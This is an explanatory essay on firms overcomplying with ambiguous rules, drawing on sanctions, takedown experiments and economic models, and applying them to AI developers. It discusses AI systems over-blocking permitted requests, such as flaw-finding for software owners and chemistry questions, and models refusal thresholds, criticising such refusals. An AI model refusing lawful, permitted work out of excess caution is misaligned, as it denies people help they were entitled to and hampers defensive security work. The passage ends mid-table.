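# Overcompliance by firms when AI rules are ambiguous, and its effects on safety

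## What overcompliance is and how to recognise it

Overcompliance means restricting or spending more than a rule requires in order to lower the risk of a penalty. A bank overcomplies when it refuses an account to a woman born in a sanctioned country, although no sanction applies to her. So does a website that deletes a lawful post because someone complained about it. The usual explanation is that a violation can bring a fine of millions, while wrongly refusing a customer loses the firm only a little revenue. Economists have set out this trade-off in formal models. AI developers now face it under export controls, privacy law and new AI statutes, but that does not show that they overcomply, or that the public is safer when they do.

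### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from sanctions, which are government bans on dealings with particular countries, companies and people. In *Secondary sanctions, overcompliance and human rights*, Douhan (2023), the United Nations' special rapporteur on unilateral sanctions, describes overcompliance as "self-imposed restraints beyond the restrictions mandated by sanctions". Her list includes refusals, but also cases where a bank accepts an authorised payment and then demands onerous paperwork, adds fees or delays the money.

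*Balancing Sanctions and Human Rights* (Opinio Juris, 2025) quotes an earlier version of her definition, which also includes restraints that a firm adopts "as a means to limit compliance costs". This broader definition would cover a bank that drops a small customer because checking the customer's papers costs more than the account earns, even if the bank has no fear of a fine. The narrower definition covers only restraints meant to protect the firm from a penalty, which keeps the two motives separate.

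American paper mills are an example of overcompliance. Their permits cap the waste they may discharge into rivers. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, found that the mills discharged on average less than 40 percent of the permitted oxygen-consuming waste and about 30 percent of the permitted suspended solids.

Undercompliance is doing less than a rule requires, whether by evading it, neglecting it or interpreting it too leniently. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and to post the report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. This looks like widespread undercompliance, but that is hard to prove.

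Over-blocking, the most visible form of overcompliance, means refusing content, requests, customers or transactions that the law allows. A chatbot over-blocks if it will not tell a parent which household cleaners make poisonous gas when mixed. Engineers call each such refusal a false positive, a harmless item that the system blocks. A false negative is a harmful item that it lets through.

A chilling effect arises when people or firms give up lawful activity because they fear legal consequences. For example, a security researcher might find a flaw in a voting machine but keep quiet because a lawyer tells her that a computer-crime statute might cover her test. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces this fear-based account to a 1978 article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer and calls it narrow and empirically weak. Penney argues that people mostly conform to what they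 believe is the social norm, and that the law is only one influence on that norm. If firms behave the same way, a company may copy its rivals' refusals without ever estimating the penalty it could face.

De-risking is a bank's decision to end its business with a whole class of customers or countries instead of judging each one. An example would be closing the accounts of every money-transfer shop that serves Somalia, including shops with spotless records. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes the aim as avoiding risk instead of managing it. FATF (2014) says its standards require a bank to drop a customer only on a case-by-case basis, where the bank cannot mitigate the risk. Wholesale closure therefore goes beyond what the standards require.

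### Ambiguous rules and blunt rules

A rule is ambiguous if a careful firm cannot determine its scope or standard in advance, and blunt if its scope is clear but covers much harmless activity along with the harmful. American constitutional law has long distinguished the two. *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) reached the U.S. Supreme Court after a man at a 1969 demonstration beside an Illinois high school was convicted under, among other things, an ordinance against noise that "tends to disturb" a school in session. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that uncertain meanings lead citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear boundaries would. He added that a clear and precise law can still reach too far, and that both faults deter lawful conduct.

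Suppose a legislature tries to stop criminals from hacking with AI by forbidding developers to "provide material help with a cyberattack", with a fine of 5 percent of yearly revenue. A student asks a chatbot how a famous computer worm spread in 1988, and a shop owner asks it to probe her own login page for weaknesses. Either answer might help an attacker, no court has yet said how much help is "material", and the developer's lawyers cannot promise that it is legally safe to reply. So the developer tunes its safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to refuse anything that resembles hacking. The student and the shop owner are both refused, even though the law may well have allowed the chatbot to answer them.

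Now the legislature rewrites the rule to forbid AI systems from searching for flaws in software that the user does not own. The new rule is clear. If a hospital technician asks an AI system to check the software in the hospital's infusion pumps, the system refuses because the manufacturer owns that software. This refusal is compliance. The rule restricts more than the harm justifies, but the legislature chose that restriction. The developer overcomplies when it switches off flaw-finding for everyone, including owners, because it cannot see who owns a piece of code.

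The remedies differ as well. Official guidance on the word "material" would help the student and the shop owner, but not the hospital technician, who needs a narrower rule. Interpretation was enough in Grayned's case, where the Court upheld the noise ordinance because Illinois judges had already read similar words in a Chicago ordinance narrowly. Developers in the European Union are still waiting for much of that kind of interpretation. The EU's AI Act requires risk management, data governance and documentation for high-risk systems before they reach the market. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes uncertainty about what those duties mean as a practical concern for developers and auditors, though such a concern does not show that their behaviour has changed.

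A firm may stay well below even a clear limit if it does not fully control its output. A mill's discharges vary with temperature, equipment and the microbes in its treatment tanks. Shimshack and Ward report that mills whose typical discharge of oxygen-consuming waste was under half the limit still committed about half of all violations for that pollutant. Some of the apparent overcompliance was a safety margin for months when discharges were unusually high. AI classifiers also make random errors, and a developer may keep a safety margin for the same reason, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

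### Four fields for comparison

AI law is young, and most of the evidence on overcompliance comes from older fields.

The United States requires licences to export certain goods, software and technology, depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory in California that shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer has, under the rule, exported it to China. The bureau's *Deemed exports* guidance exempts permanent residents of the United States. In doubtful cases officials weigh a person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, which an employer can hardly do in advance. The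 employer can apply for a licence or keep the engineer away from the controlled code. It can also stop hiring foreign engineers, although the rule does not require this.

Sanctions work largely through lists. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the names of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not deal. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that an unlisted company is also blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, so two listed shareholders with 25 percent each are enough. Liability is strict, so a firm can owe a civil penalty without knowing, or having reason to know, that its conduct was forbidden. The maximum under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation in January 2025. Settlements can be far below the maximum. Douhan cites a Californian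 payments firm, Uphold, that paid $72,230 when the statutory ceiling was over $44 million. OFAC also issues licences for otherwise forbidden dealings, but a firm may still decline a licensed payment, according to its "risk tolerance". Britain has a similar system but without America's broad country-wide bans, as OFAC's *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026) notes. A London bank that applies the American bans to all its customers may thus restrict more than British law requires.

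Content liability concerns firms that carry other people's material. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host that stores users' files is not liable for damages for their copyright infringement if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing a file after a valid notice from the copyright owner. This is a safe harbour, a provision that protects a firm from penalty if it meets stated conditions. The uploader can object with a counter-notice, and the host can then restore the file after ten to fourteen working days unless the copyright owner sues. The statute gives hosts more reason to remove files than to keep them, because a host that ignores a valid notice may lose its protection, while one that removes a lawful file in good faith is shielded from the uploader's claims.

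The EU's General Data Protection Regulation imposes broad duties on firms. They must have a legal basis for using personal data, collect no more than they need and keep it secure by "appropriate" measures. What is appropriate depends on the risk, the cost and the state of the art, so two competent lawyers can disagree about the same product. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €2 billion, even if it earns only a small part of that turnover in Europe, so withdrawing a product from Europe can look less expensive than risking the fine.

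### The problem of proof

To call a restriction overcompliance, an observer needs to know both what the law required and what the firm would have done without that law, but outsiders often know neither.

New York City's AI hiring law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their software is covered, so an employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law or may be outside it. *Null Compliance* suggests this discretion may explain why so few employers have posted audits. The city's regulator has not resolved the uncertainty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate.

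It is even harder to establish what the firm would have done without the law. An AI developer might refuse to write violent stories to protect its reputation, or stay out of a small country because support staff there would cost too much. It might hold back a feature because it does not work yet, or restrict a model to win goodwill from officials who are about to award a contract or write a statute. A company that dislikes a law also has a reason to blame it for decisions made on other grounds.

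De-risking is the best-documented case of these mixed causes. Rosenberg (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, summarised a US Treasury review that found profitability was the primary factor in banks' decisions and that reputation and unclear regulatory expectations also contributed. FATF says it is wrong to treat de-risking as purely an anti-money-laundering matter. *De-risking*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), says that money-laundering rules alone should seldom require a bank to turn a customer away. All three sources speak for bodies that write or enforce the rules and would rather the fault lay with the banks. Douhan, who rejects the legitimacy of unilateral sanctions, mainly blames unclear wording and penalties. The evidence does not clearly separate these explanations, because profitability depends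 partly on the law. Rosenberg notes that it reflects the cost of the compliance checks a risky customer requires.

Shimshack and Ward studied how mills responded when only the legal threat changed, using 14 years of data on 251 mills in 28 states. After a state regulator fined one mill, the other mills in that state cut their average discharges over the next year by about 6 percent for oxygen-consuming waste and 8 percent for solids. Even mills already well under their limits cut their discharges. When the researchers randomly reassigned the fines among the mills as a check, the effect almost disappeared.

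The result is convincing but small. The cut equals 2.4 percent of the permitted amount, and the mills were already leaving 60 to 70 percent of that amount unused. Shimshack and Ward do not try to explain this gap. Fear of fines may explain more of it than the cut suggests, since mills presumably feared fines in ordinary years too, but pressure from customers and neighbours could also contribute. Some of the cut in solids was probably a side effect, because the same treatment removes both kinds of waste. Similarly, an AI filter aimed at chemical weapons can block chemistry homework even if nobody decided to ban it.

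Four questions follow from all this, and they apply as well to a single event, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as to a whole industry:

1. What did the rule require, on the text, guidance and rulings available at the time?
2. What did the firm restrict or spend beyond that?
3. Would it have done the same without the rule? A change in behaviour after a change in legal risk alone is good evidence. A company's own explanation is weaker.
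4. What did the extra restriction stop, and where did the people it stopped go?

The first three questions determine whether a restriction is overcompliance. When a rule is ambiguous, the first question has a range of plausible answers. A firm that goes beyond the strictest plausible reading has clearly done more than the law required. A firm within the range has been cautious, and a court may later agree with its reading of the rule.

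The fourth question is what consequences overcompliance has. These can be good, as when mills discharge less pollution than the rules allow and rivers get cleaner. But FATF and Rosenberg both warn that when banks drop whole classes of customers, money moves into channels that regulators see less of. This is substitution, switching to another tool or channel when one is blocked, and it can defeat the purpose of a restriction.

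### What safety covers

AI safety has three parts. The first is preventing misuse, such as a fraudster using AI to write a thousand convincing letters from a fake bank. The second is preventing accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a company's records while tidying its files. The third is continuing defensive work and safety research, including fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them and testing AI models for dangerous behaviour.

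People tend to leave out the third part, which over-blocking damages most directly. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning it can be used for both protection and attack. A model that refuses to look for software flaws turns away both attackers and the people trying to fix those flaws. Whether this improves safety depends on how many of each were asking, how much the model would have helped them, and which group can more easily find another tool. A refusal can protect the developer from a fine and leave the hospital's pumps unrepaired, so a firm's lower legal risk does not show that the refusal improved safety.

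## What economic models predict when a rule is uncertain

When firms don't know where a court will draw the line, they have less incentive to take care because a careless firm may escape liability. But they also have a reason to take more care, since each extra precaution raises their chance of being found compliant. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that either effect can be larger. Roughly, moderate uncertainty makes firms overcomply and great uncertainty makes them undercomply.

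### The two effects

Their example is a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields, creating a risk of fire, x. The railway gains B(x) from this risk because it can run more trains and spend less on equipment that catches sparks. The farmers' expected losses are L(x). The best level of risk for society, x*, is the point where a little more risk would add as much to the farmers' losses as to the railway's gain. The railway will choose exactly x* if the law sets its limit there, everyone knows the limit, and a railway that exceeds it pays for all the damage.

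Suppose instead that the law demands "reasonable care", and the court decides only after a fire what that meant. Let F(x) be the probability that the court's limit turns out to be lower than x, which makes the railway liable. The railway now maximises B(x) − F(x)L(x). If it starts from x* and takes slightly more risk, its expected profit changes at the rate

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

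where the mark ′ means "rate of change of". The part before the minus sign is the hope of escape: extra risk causes extra damage, but there is a chance of 1 − F(x*) that the railway will not have to pay for it. The part after the minus sign is the danger of crossing the line, because extra risk also makes it likelier that the railway must pay for everything. If the total is positive, the railway takes too much risk. If it is negative, the railway is more careful than it should be.

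The risk of exceeding the limit matters so much because liability is all or nothing. A railway that barely exceeds the limit pays for every fire, including those that a lawful railway would have caused. Calfee and Craswell also consider a court that charges only for the extra damage caused by the violation. A slight violation then costs almost nothing, the second part of the formula disappears, and uncertainty leads only to undercompliance.

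Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty changes firms' behaviour even when a court errs equally often in both directions. If the possible limits are spread symmetrically around x*, overcompliance is still quite likely. Undercompliance is most likely when x* is close to zero, because the expected damage at that level is small, and so is the amount a firm would expect to pay for exceeding the limit. They also show that a firm that dislikes risk overcomplies more than one that cares only about average outcomes.

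### A worked example

Here x measures care instead of risk, so a higher number is safer. Each unit of care costs the firm 1, and the penalty for too little care is a fixed 10. The firm expects the court to require 5 units on average, but the actual requirement follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. When s is 1, the requirement has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 4 and 6.

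The firm wants the lowest total of care and expected penalty:

x + 10 × (probability that the requirement is higher than x)

One more unit of care costs 1. It reduces the probability of liability by roughly the height of the bell curve at x, so it saves 10 times that height. The firm should keep adding care as long as the curve is higher than 0.1 and stop where it falls to 0.1. With s = 1, the curve peaks at 0.399 and falls to 0.1 at 1.66 units above the average, so the firm chooses 6.66. For other values of s the stopping point is

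x = 5 + s × √(2 × ln(3.989/s))

where ln is the natural logarithm and 3.989 is 10 times the peak height of a bell curve with s = 1.

The firm must then compare this plan with taking no care. The curve is also low on the far left, where the first units of care add almost no protection, so a firm that does not intend to carry out the full plan should take no care.

| Standard deviation s | Best positive level of care | Chance of liability | Total cost | Cost of no care | Firm's choice |
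|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.02 | 2.1% | 6.23 | 10.00 | 6.02 |
| 1 | 6.66 | 4.8% | 7.14 | 10.00 | 6.66 |
| 2 | 7.35 | 12.0% | 8.55 | 9.94 | 7.35 |
| 3.5 | 6.79 | 30.4% | 9.84 | 9.23 | 0 |

With no uncertainty, the firm would choose 5 units. With s = 2, it spends almost 50 percent more to protect itself against a strict court. At s = 3.5, even 6.79 units would leave it with a 30 percent chance of paying the penalty, while doing nothing would give it a 7.7 percent chance of avoiding the penalty. Doing nothing is cheaper, so the firm chooses zero. The switch is abrupt, from about 7.3 units when s is 3.0 to zero when s is 3.01.

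The collapse depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is 20 instead of 10, a firm facing s = 3.5 chooses about 9.5 units of care, nearly twice the average requirement. So the same unclear law can lead firms to neglect care when fines are small and to overcomply heavily when fines are large.

The firm's choice also depends on how the penalty is calculated. If the firm pays 2 for each unit by which it falls short, instead of a fixed 10, it chooses exactly 5 units in all four rows. This agrees with Calfee and Craswell's result that a penalty covering only the additional harm should be multiplied by one over the chance of punishment. At 5 units that chance is one half, so the multiplier is 2.

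### The chance of being found lawful

Judging whether a firm takes too much care requires knowing the right amount, and for many laws nobody does. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, gives the example of an American tax rule under which a company can sell a business tax-free only if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets. No theory gives the ideal percentage, so he asks instead how likely the authority is to accept what the firm did.

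He reworked a simulation that Calfee and Craswell published in 1986, in which the best level for society is 500 and higher numbers mean less care. When the standard deviation is 1, the firm chooses 497. At a standard deviation of 100, it overcomplies and chooses 407. At 400 it chooses 500, and at 1,000 it undercomplies and chooses 626. By the original measure, the firm behaves almost equally well at standard deviations of 1 and 400. But its chance of being found lawful falls with every increase in uncertainty, from almost 100 percent at a standard deviation of 1 to 50 percent at 400.

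The table above shows the same pattern. As s rises from 0.5 to 2, the firm adds 1.3 units of care, but its chance of breaking the law still rises from 2 to 12 percent. A firm can therefore overcomply and still be more likely to break the law than it would be under a clear rule.

Raskolnikov uses this result to criticize officials who keep rules vague to frighten firms into caution. In one of his simulations, making the law clearer reduces the firm's effort from 0.60 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raises the chance that its conduct is lawful from 84 to 98 percent. He also argues that the caution caused by vague rules fades. Clients press their lawyers to approve cheaper interpretations, so legal advice becomes more lenient unless the regulator clarifies the rule or reminds everyone that it is still unclear.

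Raskolnikov says that these simulations do not amount to a proof. In nine of the 40 cases he took from Calfee and Craswell, the pattern does not hold throughout. In those cases, it fails where uncertainty is so great that a firm that makes no effort has at least an 8 percent chance of success. He doubts that a bell curve describes any real law with that much uncertainty, since everyone usually agrees that doing nothing is illegal.

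His doubt applies to the last row of the table, where the firm that does nothing escapes liability 7.7 percent of the time. Cutting off the part of the curve below zero makes a firm that takes no care always liable. Doing nothing then costs 10.00 and the best positive level of care costs 10.07, so the firm still takes no care, but by a narrow margin. The prediction that great uncertainty causes undercompliance is therefore weaker than the prediction that moderate uncertainty causes overcompliance.

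### When to refuse a request

An AI developer often has to choose between answering a request and refusing it. Let p be the probability that answering is illegal, V the developer's gain from a lawful answer, and L its loss if punished for an unlawful one. Answering brings (1 − p)V − pL on average, and refusing brings nothing. So the developer should refuse when p is greater than V/(V + L).

If an answer earns a developer 1 cent and a punishment costs it $1,000, the developer should expect to lose money by answering any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unlawful. At that threshold, it refuses 99,999 lawful requests to block one unlawful request, because answering the lawful ones would have earned it slightly less than $1,000.

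Weak enforcement and competition can each raise the threshold a great deal. If the authorities notice only one violation in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 1 percent. Competition gives developers a reason to refuse less because their customers can easily leave. If each refusal carries a 1 percent chance that the customer cancels a $240 subscription, V is at least $2.40 and the threshold is about 0.24 percent.

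A clear rule does not solve the problem if the developer cannot verify the facts. The rule from the previous section forbids AI systems to search for flaws in software the user does not own. Suppose 2 of every 100 people who ask for such a search lie about owning the software. An honest user gains $5 from the answer, and the developer earns 2 cents. A dishonest user does $10 of harm, and the developer pays a fine of exactly $10.

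If the developer answers all 100 requests, the 98 honest ones produce $491.96 of benefit and the two dishonest ones $20 of harm, so society gains about $472. The developer earns $1.96, pays $20 in fines and loses about $18, so it refuses everyone. Setting the fine equal to the harm, the textbook way to make a firm take harm seriously, fails here because the developer pays for all of the harm but receives only 0.4 percent of the benefit. A cheap way to prove ownership would help, but guidance on what the rule means would not.

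The developer can also refuse too few requests. If a dishonest user could do $1 million of damage and the developer still expected to pay only $10, it would answer requests it ought to refuse whenever the revenue covered that $10.

### Reports that stop informing

Regulators often punish one kind of mistake and ignore the other. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) examines how this affects the reports that American banks must file on suspicious transfers. A bank pays a fine if prosecutors prove money laundering in a transfer it did not report, but it pays nothing for reporting an honest customer, as happened to Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

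In the model, the bank checks each transfer and gets a high or low signal about whether it is criminal. The bank can either report the transfer or not, but it cannot pass on everything it knows. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's checks are right nine times out of ten. The signal is high for 90 of the criminal transfers and 990 of the honest ones. If the bank reports only the high-signal transfers, it sends 1,080 reports, and one in 12 concerns a real crime. If it reports every transfer, the rate falls to one in 100, the same as if the government picked transfers at random.

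The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose a report costs the bank $50 and the government uncovers one in ten of the criminal transfers the bank does not report. The bank will report a transfer with a high signal if the fine is more than $6,000. Only 10 of the 8,920 transfers with a low signal are criminal, so the bank will report those only if the fine is more than $446,000. If the fine is between $6,000 and $446,000, the bank reports only the transfers with a high signal, and the reports are useful. If the fine is higher, the bank reports every transfer, and investigators cannot use the reports to tell which transfers are more likely to be criminal.

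Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, together with a fee for each report so that false alarms cost the bank money. He also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government investigates those crimes harder, which already makes it riskier for the bank to leave a transfer unreported, and a higher fine would push the bank into reporting everything.

As evidence he notes that in the United States fines and reports rose while prosecutions for laundering fell, though other things could explain that. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. It found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. The model allows for this, since banks need some pressure to file useful reports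 at all. But the Italian result means that a rise in reporting alone does not show that banks are crying wolf.

A law that fined AI developers for every serious incident they failed to report, but never for filing trivial reports, would have the same design, as would liability for omitting safety warnings. Takáts notes that customers who see too many warnings stop reading them.

### When uncertainty helps

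Firms generally dislike unclear law. In a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, three quarters said they would pay more tax in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Baker and Raskolnikov explain in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* why even a firm that is indifferent to risk might want clearer law, and when it would prefer uncertainty.

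One explanation for overcompliance is that regulators mostly pursue the worst offenders. Suppose a firm makes an effort of 0.6 and the chance of enforcement equals the amount by which it falls short of what the law requires. If the law certainly requires 0.5, the firm is safe. If the law is equally likely to require 0.2 or 0.8, the average is still 0.5, but half the time the firm falls short by 0.2, so it faces a 10 percent chance of enforcement. It gets no reward for exceeding the lenient standard by a wide margin. Fines that rise with the size of the violation have the same effect.

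The result reverses when a firm needs advance permission from a cautious official, who approves only proposals that clearly exceed the standard. Suppose the chance of approval equals the amount by which the proposal exceeds what the official thinks the law requires. With an effort of 0.6 and a known requirement of 0.5, the chance is 10 percent. If the requirement is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the chance is 40 percent in the first case and zero in the second, or 20 percent on average. The firm benefits from the uncertainty because a lenient interpretation raises its chance of approval, while a very strict one cannot lower it below zero. An AI company that applies for an export licence may be in this position.

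Baker and Raskolnikov also find that uncertainty about the chance of detection or the size of the fine does not affect such a firm if the average stays the same. Their model measures the firm's profit, so it does not show that anyone is safer.

Uncertainty can help the public by making evasion harder. Takáts explains that US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and that criminals respond by splitting their money into smaller deposits. Banks must also report "suspicious" activity, a term left vague on purpose so that criminals cannot plan around it and banks have to keep learning. A developer that published the exact wording its safety classifier blocks would help people get past it. This is a reason to keep a firm's methods of detecting misuse secret, but it does not require the law itself to be vague.

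Uncertainty can also make up for a rule that is too weak. If the court in the worked example requires 5 units of care on average but 7 would be best for society, a standard deviation of 2 leads the firm to take 7.35 units. This result depends on how uncertain the rule happens to be, because the same firm would take no care if the standard deviation were 3.5.

### Weak rules and shared responsibility

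The models discussed so far have only one firm, but AI products usually involve at least two, a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a company that adapts it for a particular use such as medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The minimum is clear, so the paper addresses weak rules rather than ambiguous ones.

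The developer first pays for some amount of safety, and the application company can then add more. The two share the final product's revenue, which rises with its safety. Each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it contributes, so large contributions quickly become expensive.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety level and the firms split it equally. Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, the product reaches 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875. Now the regulator requires only the application company to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the product's safety level without regulation. The developer contributes nothing, because the application company must reach 0.49 anyway, and the developer's profit rises to 0.245. The application company contributes the full 0.49 and stops there, so its profit falls to 0.0049 and the product is less safe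 than it was without the rule.

In this version, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 cannot lower safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety under any revenue split that gives both firms a share.

Regulating both firms can instead raise both safety and profits. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product 1.0, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Both firms already wanted to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do its part. Laufer has since described the work, now published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for Fast Company Middle East. In his example of an application that writes clinical notes, the regulated company does more, but the developer may do less, and the product may end up no safer.

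The model assumes that both firms know each other's costs and that safety is a single quantity to which both can add. The second assumption is doubtful, because a hospital software company cannot easily replace safety training that the developer left out. It may withdraw the product instead, and a developer that foresees this has a reason to keep investing in safety.

In one of their numerical results, firms exceed the legal minimum even though the rule is clear and they have nothing to fear, because work on safety also makes it cheaper to improve performance. An AI company that does more than the law requires may therefore be trying to improve its product rather than responding to ambiguity.

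Another problem is that regulators have to test AI systems on limited samples. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) studied when such a regulator can keep every bad provider out of the market without driving away any good one. The condition is that any mixture of two failing systems must also fail.

Many ordinary rules do not meet this condition. Suppose that a rule limits the error rate to 10 percent each for women and men. One system has error rates of 14 percent for women and 4 percent for men, and another has the reverse. Both systems fail, but a provider that switches between them at random has an error rate of 9 percent for each group and passes. The regulator can close this loophole only by also rejecting an honest provider whose single system has a 9 percent error rate for both groups, because the test results look the same. The test causes this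 excessive restriction, so even a provider that knows the rule perfectly cannot avoid it.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

Some of the models' assumptions fit AI developers well, and these point towards overcompliance. A developer can make its safety classifier slightly stricter or looser, much as the firm in the worked example adds or removes care. It gains little from a single answer, while the maximum fines are high, as under European data protection law, and do not depend on what the answer earned.

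Actual penalties are often below the maximum and rise gradually with the seriousness of the violation. The payments firm Uphold, for example, settled its sanctions case for a tiny fraction of the maximum. If developers expect regulators to scale fines this way, they have less reason to overcomply, because a slight mistake would bring only a small fine. Weak enforcement has the same effect. Few employers have published audits under New York City's poorly enforced AI hiring law, which fits this prediction if the law covers the employers that haven't published one.

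The firm in the worked example also knows the average and the spread of what the court might require, though not the exact requirement. When an AI statute is new and no court has ruled on it, a developer's lawyers have to guess both the average and the spread. The models predict little about what firms do then. A cautious developer may prepare for the strictest reading, and another may wait to see what its competitors do.

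Companies probably differ in their attitudes to risk. The basic models assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, which reasonably describes a large company with many shareholders. A start-up that a single fine could bankrupt is likely to be more cautious, as is a manager who would lose her job over a violation. In Calfee and Craswell's model, such caution increases overcompliance.

When the penalty is compensation for the damage, Calfee and Craswell find undercompliance most likely where the acceptable risk is close to zero, as it is when an AI system could help to cause mass deaths. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, however much damage it causes. A developer might therefore refuse too many questions about household chemicals, where fines are the main concern, and still spend too little on preventing a catastrophe.

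Of the assumptions in these economic models, the one that fits AI worst is that more care always means less harm. The railway that overcomplies wastes money on spark arresters, but it makes the fields safer. An AI developer can reduce its legal risk by building a classifier that separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or by keeping its current classifier and refusing more requests. Improving accuracy is expensive and takes time, while refusing more takes only a change of setting. Both count as care in the economic models, but refusing more also stops defensive work.

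## Experiments with false takedown notices and with managers

A researcher can test a firm for overcompliance by sending it a complaint that she knows is false. She puts a plainly lawful text online, tells the company hosting it that the text breaks the law, and sees whether the company removes it. Because she chose the text, she knows what the law required, which outsiders usually don't. Three tests of this kind between 2003 and 2011 covered 19 firms in four countries, and 14 of the firms took something down.

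### Complaints about dead authors

Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (2004), in *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace*, describe a "mystery shopper" test of two internet providers, one British and one American. They posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, with each provider. They then used a free email address to complain of copyright infringement in the name of the John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation, which does not exist. The British provider removed the page within about a day.

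The American provider asked for more information. According to EDRi's *Study* (2004), a digital rights network's report on the test, the provider replied to the third email by requesting a statement "under penalty of perjury", as US copyright law requires, and the researchers stopped there. Ahlert (2004), in *How Liberty was lost on the internet*, blames the difference on European law, which did not specify how a host should handle a complaint. But the test used only one firm in each country, so it cannot separate the effect of the law from the two companies' own practices.

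Later that year *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) reported a larger test on ten Dutch providers for the campaign group Bits of Freedom. The test used an 1871 text by Multatuli, the pen name of Eduard Douwes Dekker, who died in 1887. The page gave the date and stated that the work was in the public domain. A fictional legal adviser to a fictional "E.D. Dekkers society" wrote from a Hotmail address to claim the copyright. He warned each provider that it would be liable under European law if it did not act immediately.

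Seven of the ten hosts removed the page, and none showed any sign of having read it. Yourhosting removed it after three hours, telling the complainant that it normally wanted written notice with proof but was making an exception. Tiscali replaced the page after a day, although it had told the complainant that customers got 48 hours. iFast sent the complainant its customer's address, telephone number and date of birth without being asked, and removed the page after he threatened legal action.

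Two of the seven providers, Planet Internet and Demon, first sent the complainant a form. He had to identify himself, describe the infringement, supply any proof and protect the provider against liability for the removal. Nas's team filled it in with a made-up address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and repeated the claim without new evidence. Both providers then told the customer to take the page down within 48 hours. The American test might have ended the same way if the researchers had been willing to lie in a formal statement. Such a form may discourage dishonest complainants, but these two providers did not use it to check whether the complaint was true.

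Of the three providers that kept the page, only XS4ALL did so because it was lawful. It had a lawyer explain to the complainant that copyright ends 70 years after an author's death. UPC refused because it could not verify that he represented the society. Freeler sent only automatic replies, so it would presumably have ignored a genuine complaint too. Nas had worked for XS4ALL until 2002 and still advised it, though she says it got the same treatment as the others. XS4ALL also had unusual experience, having spent years in court against Scientology over documents on a customer's home page.

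The seven providers that removed the material probably did more than the law required. The European directive on electronic commerce protected a host that did not know of apparently illegal material, or that removed it promptly once it knew. A Dutch court had added in 1999 that a host could be liable if the notice left no reasonable doubt about the infringement. Here the page's age was written on it, which left plenty of doubt.

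Seven in ten still overstates how often a customer would lose a lawful page, because Nas arranged for the customer never to reply. Demon asked him either to remove the text or to explain why it didn't infringe anyone's rights. The host LaDot said that if he claimed to have permission, the complainant would have to go to the police or a court. A short email might have saved the page at either firm, while at Yourhosting it would have had to arrive within three hours.

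The sample is also tiny. Even if the ten providers had been chosen at random, a removal rate of 70 percent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

### The Indian notices

India issued new rules for online intermediaries in April 2011. An intermediary that learned of forbidden material from an "affected person" had to act within 36 hours to keep its protection from liability. Forbidden material included anything "disparaging", anything "relating or encouraging money laundering or gambling" and anything that could "harm minors in any way". The rules did not define these terms.

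For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven prominent firms, whose names he withheld. In most of the notices, he did not explain how the material had harmed him. Six of the seven firms took material down.

| Firm | Target of the notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
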